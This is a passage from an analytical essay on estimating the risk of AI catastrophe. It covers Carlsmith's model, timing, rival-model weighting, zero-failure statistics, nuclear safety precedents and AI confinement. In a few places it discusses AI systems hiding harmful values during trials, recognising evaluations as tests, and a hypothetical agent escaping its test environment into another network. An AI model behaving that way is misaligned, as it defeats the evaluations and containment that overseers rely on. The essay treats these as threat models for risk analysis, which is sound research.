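Analysts can exploit the same habit to argue for catastrophe. If an analyst lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Few readers would object to any of the ten figures, and adding more such routes pushes the total towards certainty.

Such lists usually treat the routes as more independent than they are. Suppose all ten routes require an AI system with harmful goals, the probability of such a system is 20%, and each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has an overall probability of 10%, but the probability that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20%.

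An analyst can also multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, rather than those needed for catastrophe. If humanity must solve six problems to survive and has a 0.8 probability of solving each, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. This structure leaves out survival by luck or improvisation, just as Carlsmith's may leave out other routes to catastrophe.

Rewording a model without changing its logic does not change its estimate. Carlsmith's model still gives 5.1% if an analyst replaces each premise with its denial and each probability p with 1 − p. The estimate changes when the analyst claims that different conditions are necessary, or when experts give middling answers to a different set of questions.

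The model's structure also affects the distribution of simulated results. In the example with three independent steps, each either 0.1 or 0.9, the mean risk was 12.5% and half the draws fell below 1%. If those three steps were instead necessary for survival, the mean risk would be 87.5% and half the draws would be above 99%. The claim in Froolow's first essay that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depends on treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires every step to happen.

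Soares's structure fits a world in which many developers are building dangerous systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, while Carlsmith's fits a world in which people notice failures and have several chances to correct them. Neither fits every case, so an analyst who is unsure which applies should calculate the risk under both.

### Adding time to Carlsmith's model

Froolow's second essay on AI risk tests one structural assumption in detail. Carlsmith's model estimates the probability that all the conditions for a catastrophe will hold, but it doesn't account for other events that might happen first. For example, researchers might completely solve alignment while the catastrophe was still developing, or a nuclear war might end the race to build AI.

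Froolow changed the model to simulate which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment that removes this risk completely, or a catastrophe with another cause. The third group includes pandemics, permanent totalitarian rule, and disasters that people cause deliberately with AI. The simulation assumes that someone builds advanced AI by 2070, and each run draws dates from the answers to a survey that Froolow conducted in 2022.

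He kept the probability of each step fixed at its average so that only the change in structure could affect the result. Adding time lowered the risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of the probability removed from this risk moved to other disasters, so the chance of a good future rose by less than three percentage points.

The survey answers help explain the fall. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only those dates would always put the solution after the catastrophe, but about 20% of responses put the solution first. In an invented example, the catastrophe is expected in 2055 and the solution in 2060, and each date has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten years. The solution then comes first 36% of the time.

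Froolow's sensitivity checks mostly concerned timing. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Only one respondent expected alignment to be solved before advanced AI was invented, so the result depends on solutions that arrive between invention and catastrophe. In an exploratory version of the model, a reliable test for misaligned systems could also prevent a catastrophe if it arrived before those systems encountered high-risk situations. This lowered the estimated risk further, though Froolow had less confidence in this version.

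These checks don't cover a likely connection between the dates and the probabilities. If alignment is hard, the solution will probably come later and the systems people build in the meantime will be more dangerous. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the original chain gives a 3.6% risk if it is easy and 16% if it is hard. The average is 9.8%. Suppose also that something else comes first in 52% of the easy cases and 12% of the hard ones, or 32% on average. The risk is then (0.48 × 3.6% + 0.88 × 16%) / 2, or 7.9%. Using only the averages, which ignores the connection, would give 6.7%.

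The race may also count the same alignment solution twice. A respondent may have given a low probability that the problem would grow until humans lost power because they already expected researchers to solve alignment in time. The race would then lower the risk estimate again for the same reason. Froolow tried to distinguish between alignment that is easy from the start and alignment that takes years of work, but the original survey questions didn't require respondents to do so.

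Froolow doesn't claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's in general. His model treats alignment as a single discovery that depends on time, though progress might depend more on money or expertise and come in stages. He also notes that the model can't easily represent governments that respond to danger by changing how much they spend on research. His result is good evidence that the model should include timing, but the 6.7% figure is only as reliable as these further assumptions.

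### Several arguments in one model

Martin, Chrisman and Englander built an interactive model that combines Carlsmith's premises with arguments of a different kind. They call Carlsmith's approach an "inside view" because it works through the mechanism that would produce a catastrophe. An "outside view" starts instead from how similar cases have turned out. Their model draws on five comparisons:

- More intelligent species have displaced others, and advanced AI might do the same to humans.
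- Earlier predictions of human extinction, including carefully argued ones, have often been wrong.
- It would be surprising if this century happened to be the most important in history, although unusually fast economic growth makes that less surprising.
- Long-range forecasts have a mixed record, especially when they depend on abstract arguments.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will transform society.

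The user enters probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, judges how strongly the outside-view arguments point to a catastrophe, and sets weights at each level. One weight sets how much the inside view counts relative to the outside view, and others set how much the user's estimates and those of Carlsmith's reviewers count within the inside view.

The starting example in the published walk-through gives a risk of 0.37%, before the model adds the reviewers' inputs or the outside view. The median from the reviewers' inputs is 9.15%, about 25 times as high. A simple average, which weights the two figures equally, would be 4.8%.

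The effect of the outside view depends on what the user thinks it implies. The next table takes the reviewers' 9.15% as the inside view and uses two invented outside-view estimates, again with a plain weighted average:

| Inside weight : outside weight | Outside view of 2% | Outside view of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view only | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 : 1 | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| Outside view only | 2.0% | 30.0% |

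Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than it has by default. The change would lower the risk estimate for a user who emphasises failed predictions of extinction and raise it for one who emphasises the displacement of other species.

Some of these arguments don't fit well into a weighted average. The record of failed predictions is a reason to trust the causal model less, but it doesn't provide a rival probability of AI catastrophe, as another causal model would. The analyst still has to decide what to believe if the causal model is wrong. The arguments also overlap. Carlsmith's case already relies on the idea that intelligence brings power, so giving separate weight to the comparison with species may count that idea twice.

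### How finely to divide a model

The workshop participants also found several of Carlsmith's premises hard to estimate because each covered too many different situations. To judge whether a misaligned system would cause great damage, for example, they had to consider worlds where aligned systems were already helping to defend people, worlds where earlier failures had prompted a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appeared with almost no warning. They suggested splitting the premise about alignment difficulty into one question about whether anyone builds a misaligned system and another about how hard it is to build an aligned one.

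Dividing a broad premise into narrower ones makes disagreements easier to find. Two experts who give the broad premise 20% and 80% may agree about most of its parts. A network security expert who doesn't know about AI can also answer a narrow question without judging the whole argument.

But the narrow answers have to be more accurate to justify the extra steps. Because the probabilities are multiplied, their errors are easiest to compare as ratios, or as differences in logarithms. If the analyst splits one step into two with independent errors, the overall error shrinks only when each new logarithmic error is less than about 71% (1/√2) of the original. If the errors are identical, because the expert misunderstands both steps in the same way, each must be less than half the original.

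Adding steps to a model also adds links between them, and doubling the number of parameters more than quadruples the number of possible correlations. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable needs eight probabilities if it has three yes-or-no causes and 1,024 if it has ten. Murray and colleagues didn't make every variable depend on all the others, partly because the calculations would have been too demanding.

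Modeling time and feedback adds still more parameters. Defenders respond during an attack, and attackers then change their methods. An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the analyst would need separate variables for each period or a different kind of model. As an alternative, Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a simpler model and updating it often, but they report that participants worried the field lacks the resources to keep up.

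Each division also creates another chance for assumptions to conflict. Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often refer to success on a broad range of intellectual tests, while Carlsmith's first premise concerns systems that can plan and gain power. An analyst who takes the date from an AGI forecast and the later probabilities from Carlsmith's reviewers is combining estimates about different systems, so the product doesn't describe any single scenario, even though each number may be reasonable.

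Martin, Chrisman and Englander suggest a shorter version of Carlsmith's model as one remedy. It combines timelines with incentives, keeps alignment difficulty, and merges the last three premises into one question about takeover. Carlsmith's figures would become 52%, 40% and 25%, and the total would still be about 5%. If an expert who had answered the six original questions gave a very different total when answering these three directly, the number of steps would be affecting the estimate.

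The workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' study doubted that current evidence justifies highly detailed models, which can look precise while depending on poorly supported assumptions. That doubt seems right for a model meant to estimate total risk. But a company deciding where best to block an attack needs more detail, because a single broad step called "the attack succeeds" would not show the places where the company could block it.

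### What to do with rival models

When several structures remain plausible, the analyst can report their results side by side. For the three structures at the start of this section, the analyst would report 12.5%, 16.9% and 23.4% and explain what each includes. The analyst then doesn't have to judge which structure is most likely, and readers can see which assumption accounts for the difference.

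Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. But agreement should increase confidence only if the models don't share the same errors. If nine models all relied on tests that understate an AI system's abilities, their risk estimates could agree closely and all be too low. Also, when results are reported side by side, a regulator who needs one number has to choose it, perhaps without knowing how plausible each model is.

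The analyst can instead give each model a branch weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three structures produce

0.5 × 12.5% + 0.3 × 16.9% + 0.2 × 23.4% = 16.0%

Assigning weights to rival risk models makes the judgment between them explicit and lets other people enter their own weights. But the models are usually all simplifications, so it is hard to interpret a weight as the probability that a model is true. A structure nobody has proposed gets a weight of zero. Adding several similar models that omit the same route to harm can also make the result look more secure without making it more accurate.

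*Bayesian model averaging* bases the weights on evidence. The analyst starts with a prior weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new weight of model *k* ∝ prior weight of *k* × P(observations, given model *k*)

Suppose two weather models start with equal weights. Over five days, one forecasts an 80% chance of rain each day and the other forecasts 60%. If it rains every day, the first model's weight rises to 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.6⁵), or 81%. Jackson and colleagues report that this method has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts, with narrower ranges than the unweighted models gave. They suggest that AI risk modellers could combine models in a similar way.

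The weights on the weather models come from how well they predict events that happen often. Models of AI catastrophe have no comparable record, and years without a catastrophe give little evidence about which model is more accurate. Suppose one model puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and both start with a weight of 50%. After five years without a catastrophe, the weight of the first falls only to 48.9%. The averaged risk would still depend almost entirely on the prior weights, which are expert judgments.

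Until better evidence exists, showing the models' results side by side is the most informative starting point. An analyst who also needs an average should publish the weights and show how the average changes under other weights, without presenting it as a test of the models.

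## What can be tested when no failures have been recorded

The tests described so far vary a model's numbers or structure and compare the results with one another, but never with events. A result can therefore pass all of them and still be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated the Earth's age from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. He got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the actual age of about 4.5 billion years. His model left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, and no change to the temperature or the conductivity could have revealed the omission.

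Jackson and colleagues note that showing that an AI risk model is accurate requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. Analysts therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, starting with the absence of failures.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without failing, and each trial independently had the same probability *p* of failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

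(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. The rule gives a bound of 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 15% after 20, though the exact bound after 20 is 13.9%.

The bound does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being lower. It means that a system with a higher failure probability would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. To say how likely each value of *p* is, the analyst also needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes what she believed before the trials. Beta distributions are convenient for this, because *n* trials without failure simply add *n* to β, and the mean becomes

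α / (α + β + n)

| Prior | Mean before any trials | After 20 clean trials | After 1,000 clean trials | After 20 clean trials and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.10% | 8.7% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 2.4% | 0.05% | 6.8% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.33% | 0.01% | 3.5% |

Beta(1, 1) treats every failure probability as equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) is another common choice for an analyst who claims to know little. Beta(0.1, 9.9) suits an analyst who already expects failures to be rare. If three analysts start from these priors and see the same 20 trials without a failure, the highest estimate is 14 times the lowest.

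A longer record without failures doesn't remove this disagreement. As *n* grows, each mean approaches α / n, so the estimate from Beta(1, 1) stays at least ten times as high as the estimate from Beta(0.1, 9.9). A single failure narrows the gap much more. If the 21st trial fails, the highest estimate is only about 2.5 times the lowest.

### What counts as a trial

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and equally risky, and someone has to judge which trials qualify. Nuclear analysts faced this problem in the 1970s with core melts, accidents in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) noted that no commercial reactor had had a core melt, and that this gave "at best an upper bound" on the probability. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300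 reactor-years. Naval reactors had run for another 2,000, but the reviewers doubted that the naval record applied. Under the rule of three, the commercial record alone gives an upper bound of 1% per reactor-year, while adding a naval record that also had no core melts would lower the bound to 0.13%.

For an AI system, a trial could be a conversation, a model release or a year of use. A million conversations without a catastrophe limit the risk to about 3 in a million per conversation, which would still allow 3,000 catastrophes in a billion conversations. If the analyst counts years instead, four years without a catastrophe limit the risk only to 53% a year.

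The conversations aren't independent either, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. A million conversations in similar circumstances may test a particular flaw only once. The risk also changes as developers release more capable models and people connect them to new tools. Touzet and colleagues doubt that watching a system in the laboratory can show with certainty how it will behave in other environments or interact with users.

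An AI that concealed harmful values, as Bostrom fears, would behave as well in early trials as a safe AI. Good behaviour in those trials therefore gives no reason to think that an AI is safe rather than concealing harmful values. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the related worry that a system may recognise today's evaluations as tests.

Human extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Ord and colleagues recount that the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this point about particle accelerators. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to check the record would be on a surviving planet and would find a clean one. The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave survivors, so a clean record is better evidence about those.

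### Allowing for a flawed argument

When the record can't show that a risk is low, analysts may argue that it is low from theory or from a model. Ord and colleagues point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only *if the argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

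Suppose a report puts a risk at 0.1%. A reader thinks the report has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 5% if it did. Her overall estimate should be

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

or about 0.35%. Almost three quarters of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the estimate now depends mainly on two judgments that the report did not contain:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed is 1% | Risk if flawed is 5% | Risk if flawed is 20% |
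|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Errors are also more likely in long arguments. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

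The Brookhaven argument was flawed because it relied on the survival of planets and stars without allowing for Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers. They noticed the flaw only after the collider had run for five years. But their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flawed safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

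The correction matters most for extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that. The correction matters much less for larger estimates. If an argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% barely changes and an estimate of 50% falls to about 48%.

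Nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed, so the correction relies on a guess. Leaving it out is also a guess, because it assumes that the flaw adds nothing to the risk. This uncertainty is a good reason to show a table like the one above instead of a single corrected figure.

A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments each put the risk at 0.1% and each have a 5% chance of being flawed, there is only a 0.25% chance that both are flawed, and the overall risk estimate falls from 0.35% to 0.11%. The reduction would be smaller if two AI safety arguments relied on the same capability tests.

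### How a nuclear estimate fared

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction. A record with no core melts could not have confirmed that estimate until it reached about 60,000 reactor-years.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the factor of five was too small, though they couldn't say by how much, or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. One calculation they criticised concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. To estimate how often three neighbouring rods would fail together, the study's authors used two extreme models:

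- If each rod fails independently 1 time in 10,000, all three fail 1 time in a trillion.
- If 1% of single failures take the other rods with them, all three fail 1 time in a million.

The estimate of 1 in a billion is the geometric mean of two figures. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and would have preferred a pair of bounds to a single number.

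The group thought expert judgment was necessary, and often reliable when experienced engineers estimated single steps. They noted that nobody had guessed the overall probability of a core melt. They were more worried about judgments on events that no one had experience with, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

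Even the study's defenders agreed that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked the committee's chairman, Harold Lewis, whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," he replied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the Commission also stopped regarding the overall numerical estimate as reliable.

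In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Lewis and colleagues had cited 659 reactor-years of operation for American and foreign light-water reactors, the type the study covered. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time is about 3%. But one accident in 659 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 26,000, so the accident didn't clearly refute the estimate of 1 in 20,000.

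The study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of the total risk. The study had listed small leaks of coolant and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators had paid too little attention to this. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread what was happening. But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed, and they thought it dealt inadequately with events that disable several safety systems at once. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted.

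### Learning from near misses

Even when no reactor core has melted, analysts can use *precursor analysis*, in which they take an actual fault or near miss and calculate how likely it was to become an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken for some time.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has two backup pumps, each of which independently fails 1% of the time. The reactor is damaged if both pumps fail, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. An inspector then finds that one pump has been broken for six weeks. During those weeks the plant depended on the other pump alone, and the risk was

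6/52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000115

which is as much as the plant would normally face in more than 11 years. If inspectors keep finding broken pumps far more often than the model predicts, the model is wrong, even though no reactor has been damaged.

This still requires a model for the rest of the path. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated how likely the fire had been to cause a core melt. The estimate depended on how long certain valves would keep working. Several had failed after a known time, and the study assumed a standard curve for the rest. Lewis and colleagues found no prior reason to believe the curve was right, and thought it especially doubtful for repairs, which always take some minimum time. They also thought the study gave too little credit to people's ability to improvise, which had helped at Browns Ferry.

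In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of the *Reactor Safety Study*'s successor, NUREG-1150, which covered five power plants. For questions that experiments couldn't settle, such as how molten fuel would damage the building around a reactor, the analysts asked panels of specialists for probability distributions and carried these through to the final result. Readers could then see where the uncertainty came from, which addressed one of the main complaints about the earlier study. The specialists were still estimating events that had hardly ever happened, so the procedure made their judgments easier to inspect but didn't show that they were correct.

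### The case against using the numbers in policy

Reactor analysts could count how often pumps and valves failed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record. They consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

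No past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, so a forecaster cannot estimate its probability from similar cases, as a car insurer does. She also lacks a reliable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it, like the one astronomers use to calculate asteroid risks. She can ask to be trusted because of her record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over, and that ordinary records provide almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities.

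Narayanan and Kapoor support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Another also knows it but never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first scores better on a standard scoring rule.

The test needs fewer questions if both forecasters answer the same ones, because their scores then differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if all of them concerned such rare events. Smaller probabilities are still hard to test. By the rule of three, rejecting a forecast of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 events that fail to happen. Even a good record on 30,000 other rare events would not show that the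 forecaster understands AI.

The estimates also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters were at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, without a justification that the public can examine. They don't object to forecasts of nearer and clearer milestones, such as economic effects.

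Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can assign probabilities to unique events, but they deny that AI risk estimates are reliable enough to justify costly policies. Some critics missed this main point when they replied that probability is a measure of belief, so nobody needs a record of past catastrophes to state one. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses their essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning on these grounds.

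In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that putting numbers on beliefs makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well, and that forecasts can complement other tools such as scenario planning. This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but a record of predicting AI progress covers only some of the steps towards a catastrophe.

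The best reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which predates the essay, notes that risk managers often have to use rough, disputed probabilities from experts because doing nothing is also a choice. One of the essay's readers similarly objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader added that if governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, they should also check that those policies help when the risk is high.

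Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against single headline figures is convincing. A government would be wrong to rely on the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% as if it were a measurement. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low, and the argument applies less to a model that breaks the risk into steps, because critics can examine each step and researchers can test some of them.

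### Testing parts of a model

Component failures can provide evidence long before a whole system fails. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany found that the emergency shutdown system did not work. According to Lewis and colleagues, this was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the shutdown system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. This rate, estimated without an accident, was four to five times the one in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

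Jackson and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI with *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people such as novice hackers perform a task when they can use an AI model. They recommend comparing the risk model's estimates with the results of these studies before adding those results to the risk model, because it can't be tested against data it already includes.

In the hospital example, some specialists thought the attackers would succeed in spreading their software 70% of the time, and others thought 30%. Suppose researchers stage 20 attacks on a copy of the hospital's network. If 14 succeed, that result is almost 900 times as likely under the first view as under the second, which nearly settles the disagreement. If 10 succeed, that result has only about a 3% chance under either view, which suggests that the true figure is somewhere in between and that both groups are wrong.

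Such tests can't cover the steps that matter most in a model of total catastrophe. Carlsmith's reviewers disagree so much about disempowerment that, even if experiments settled all his other premises, the highest estimate of the total risk would still be 190 times the lowest. Later steps also depend on how people respond to a real emergency, which a staged emergency can only partly imitate.

In *backtesting*, an analyst enters the conditions of an earlier year into the whole model and checks whether it reproduces that year's losses. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small companies implies 10 × 200 × 0.064, or 128 successful attacks a year. If the records for that year contained only 64, the model might be wrong by a factor of two, or half the victims might not have reported the attack. Participants in the workshop warned that sources differ widely on the damage attacks cause. A match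 would not be conclusive either, because a model with twice the true number of attempts and half the true success rate gives the same total. A backtest on attacks without AI checks only the baseline, not the increase that AI causes.

Jackson and colleagues also propose checks within the model that need no outcome data. If large changes to an input barely affect the result, an error in that input probably matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that neither check shows the model is accurate.

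A ranking that stays the same across expert panels is weaker evidence than it appears, because the structure of the model may produce it automatically. Birnbaum importance always ranks the least likely step of an AND chain first, so panels that agree on which step is least likely will also agree on which is most important, whether or not that step exists in reality. Checking for stability is more useful when the ranking fails, because a company can't use a ranking that changes with every panel to decide which safeguard to build first.

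### What the incidents of 2026 can show

AI incidents can serve as precursors to more serious failures, as broken pumps do for reactor accidents. Suppose that in 2026 an AI agent gets out of its test environment and into another company's network. The incident proves that this step is possible and shows which safeguard failed. Investigators may also learn how long the agent went unnoticed and whether people stopped it. An analyst could use these findings to revise the probabilities of containment, detection and response.

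To estimate a probability from incidents, the analyst also needs to know how many times agents could have done the same thing and didn't. Companies rarely publish that number. Ten escapes in 1,000 test runs would suggest a rate of 1%, while ten in a million would suggest 0.001%. If hundreds of copies of one model take part in the same escape, that is closer to one event than to hundreds. The developer will presumably fix the fault, so the old rate may not apply to the next version.

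Evidence about one step also has a limited effect on the total. In the Bostrom–Goertzel model, containment fails with probability 0.51, and the overall risk is 0.25. If incidents proved that containment always fails, the risk would rise to 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.50. It could not rise further without new evidence about the AI's goals. This higher estimate assumes that today's agents escape for the same reasons as a superintelligence would.

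The frequency of catastrophe is much harder to infer. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. Suppose an analyst counts 100 AI incidents a year that cause at least $1 million of damage. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, one that causes at least $1 trillion should occur once in 10,000 years. If they become only five times rarer, it should occur about once in 156 years.

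A few years of data might distinguish these two patterns among incidents that cost up to $100 million, but it would not show that the same pattern continues up to a trillion dollars. Small and large asteroids follow the same physics, but a company's misconfiguration of an agent and a permanent loss of human control may have quite different causes.

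## Whether the decision changes

Even when neither records nor experiments can settle a risk estimate, people have to decide what to do about the risk, and disagreement doesn't always make that decision harder. Baum and colleagues derived a probability of catastrophe of 0.10 from Goertzel's position and 0.51 from Bostrom's, and they note that both are high enough to justify extensive regulation. A government deciding only whether to regulate could therefore leave the dispute unresolved. It would have to reconsider if both figures were far too high, and Baum and colleagues suspect that their combined estimate may be too high by several orders of magnitude.

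Other decisions can depend on a small change in a single weight, even when the total risk barely moves.

### Confining an AI

Baum and colleagues' example is *confinement*, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world, for example by disconnecting it from the internet and keeping it in a cage that blocks radio signals. Confinement makes it harder for a dangerous AI to take control. But an AI that has little contact with people may learn less about what they value, so its makers may be more likely to fail to give it safe goals.

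Bostrom has favoured strong confinement, and proposed a single international project that would physically isolate its scientists. Goertzel criticised that proposal. He expects an AI to be less likely to go wrong if it engages with many human minds as it develops.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect. Suppose confinement lowers the probability that containment fails by 0.08 and raises the probability that humans fail to give the AI safe goals by 0.10:

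| Figures used | Risk without confinement | Risk with confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.513 | 0.52 × 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.494 |
| Goertzel's | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105 |

Confinement lowers the risk by 0.019 on Bostrom's figures and raises it by 0.005 on Goertzel's. If *w* is the weight on Bostrom as a whole expert, confinement is the better choice when

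0.019w > 0.005(1 − w), so w > 0.21

A government could give Bostrom any weight from 0.25 to 1 and still choose confinement, although the estimated risk would range from 0.20 to 0.49. Lowering his weight from 0.22 to 0.20 changes the estimate by less than 0.01 but reverses the choice.

Weighting each position separately gives a similar result. With the paper's weights, confinement lowers the risk only from 0.254 to 0.253. Reducing the weight on Bostrom's view of human-given goals from 0.30 to 0.25 makes confinement the worse option. Reducing the weight on his view of the AI's own goals from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the risk by about 0.1 but leave the choice unchanged, because the probability it affects multiplies the risk of both options equally.

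The choice also depends on the assumed effects of confinement. On Bostrom's figures, confinement lowers the risk however much it raises the probability of failing to give the AI safe goals, because that probability is already 0.9 and can't exceed 1. On Goertzel's figures, it lowers the risk if that probability rises by less than 0.076. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers might keep the rise small by giving the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and ethical reasoning. If that kept the rise below 0.076, confinement would lower the risk on both sets of figures, and the choice would no longer depend on the weight given to each.

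The weights would also stop mattering if the effects of confinement were proportional. If confinement multiplied the probability of containment failure by 0.85 and that of goal failure by 1.10, the risk would be 0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935 times as large using either expert's figures. An analyst advising on confinement may therefore learn more by studying its effects than by trying to decide which expert is right.

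### The value of information

The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something before a decision reduces the expected loss:

value of information = lowest expected loss without the information − average of the lowest expected losses with it

Suppose the risk of a harm is either 1% or 9%, with equal chance. The harm would cost a company 100, and a remedy that eliminates the risk costs 4. Without more information, the company expects to lose 5 if it does nothing and 4 if it buys the remedy, so it should buy the remedy. If it could learn the risk first, it would buy the remedy only when the risk was 9%. Its expected loss would then be (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so the information is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

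The same information has a different value if the price of the remedy changes:

| Cost of the remedy | Best choice without the information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy | 0 |
| 2 | Buy | 0.5 |
| 4 | Buy | 1.5 |
| 5 | Either | 2 |
| 8 | Don't buy | 0.5 |
| 10 | Don't buy | 0 |

The company is equally uncertain about the risk in every row. The remedy is too expensive at a cost of 10 even if the risk is 9%, and it is worth buying at a cost of 0.5 even if the risk is 1%. Research is worth most when buying the remedy and going without it are almost equally good.

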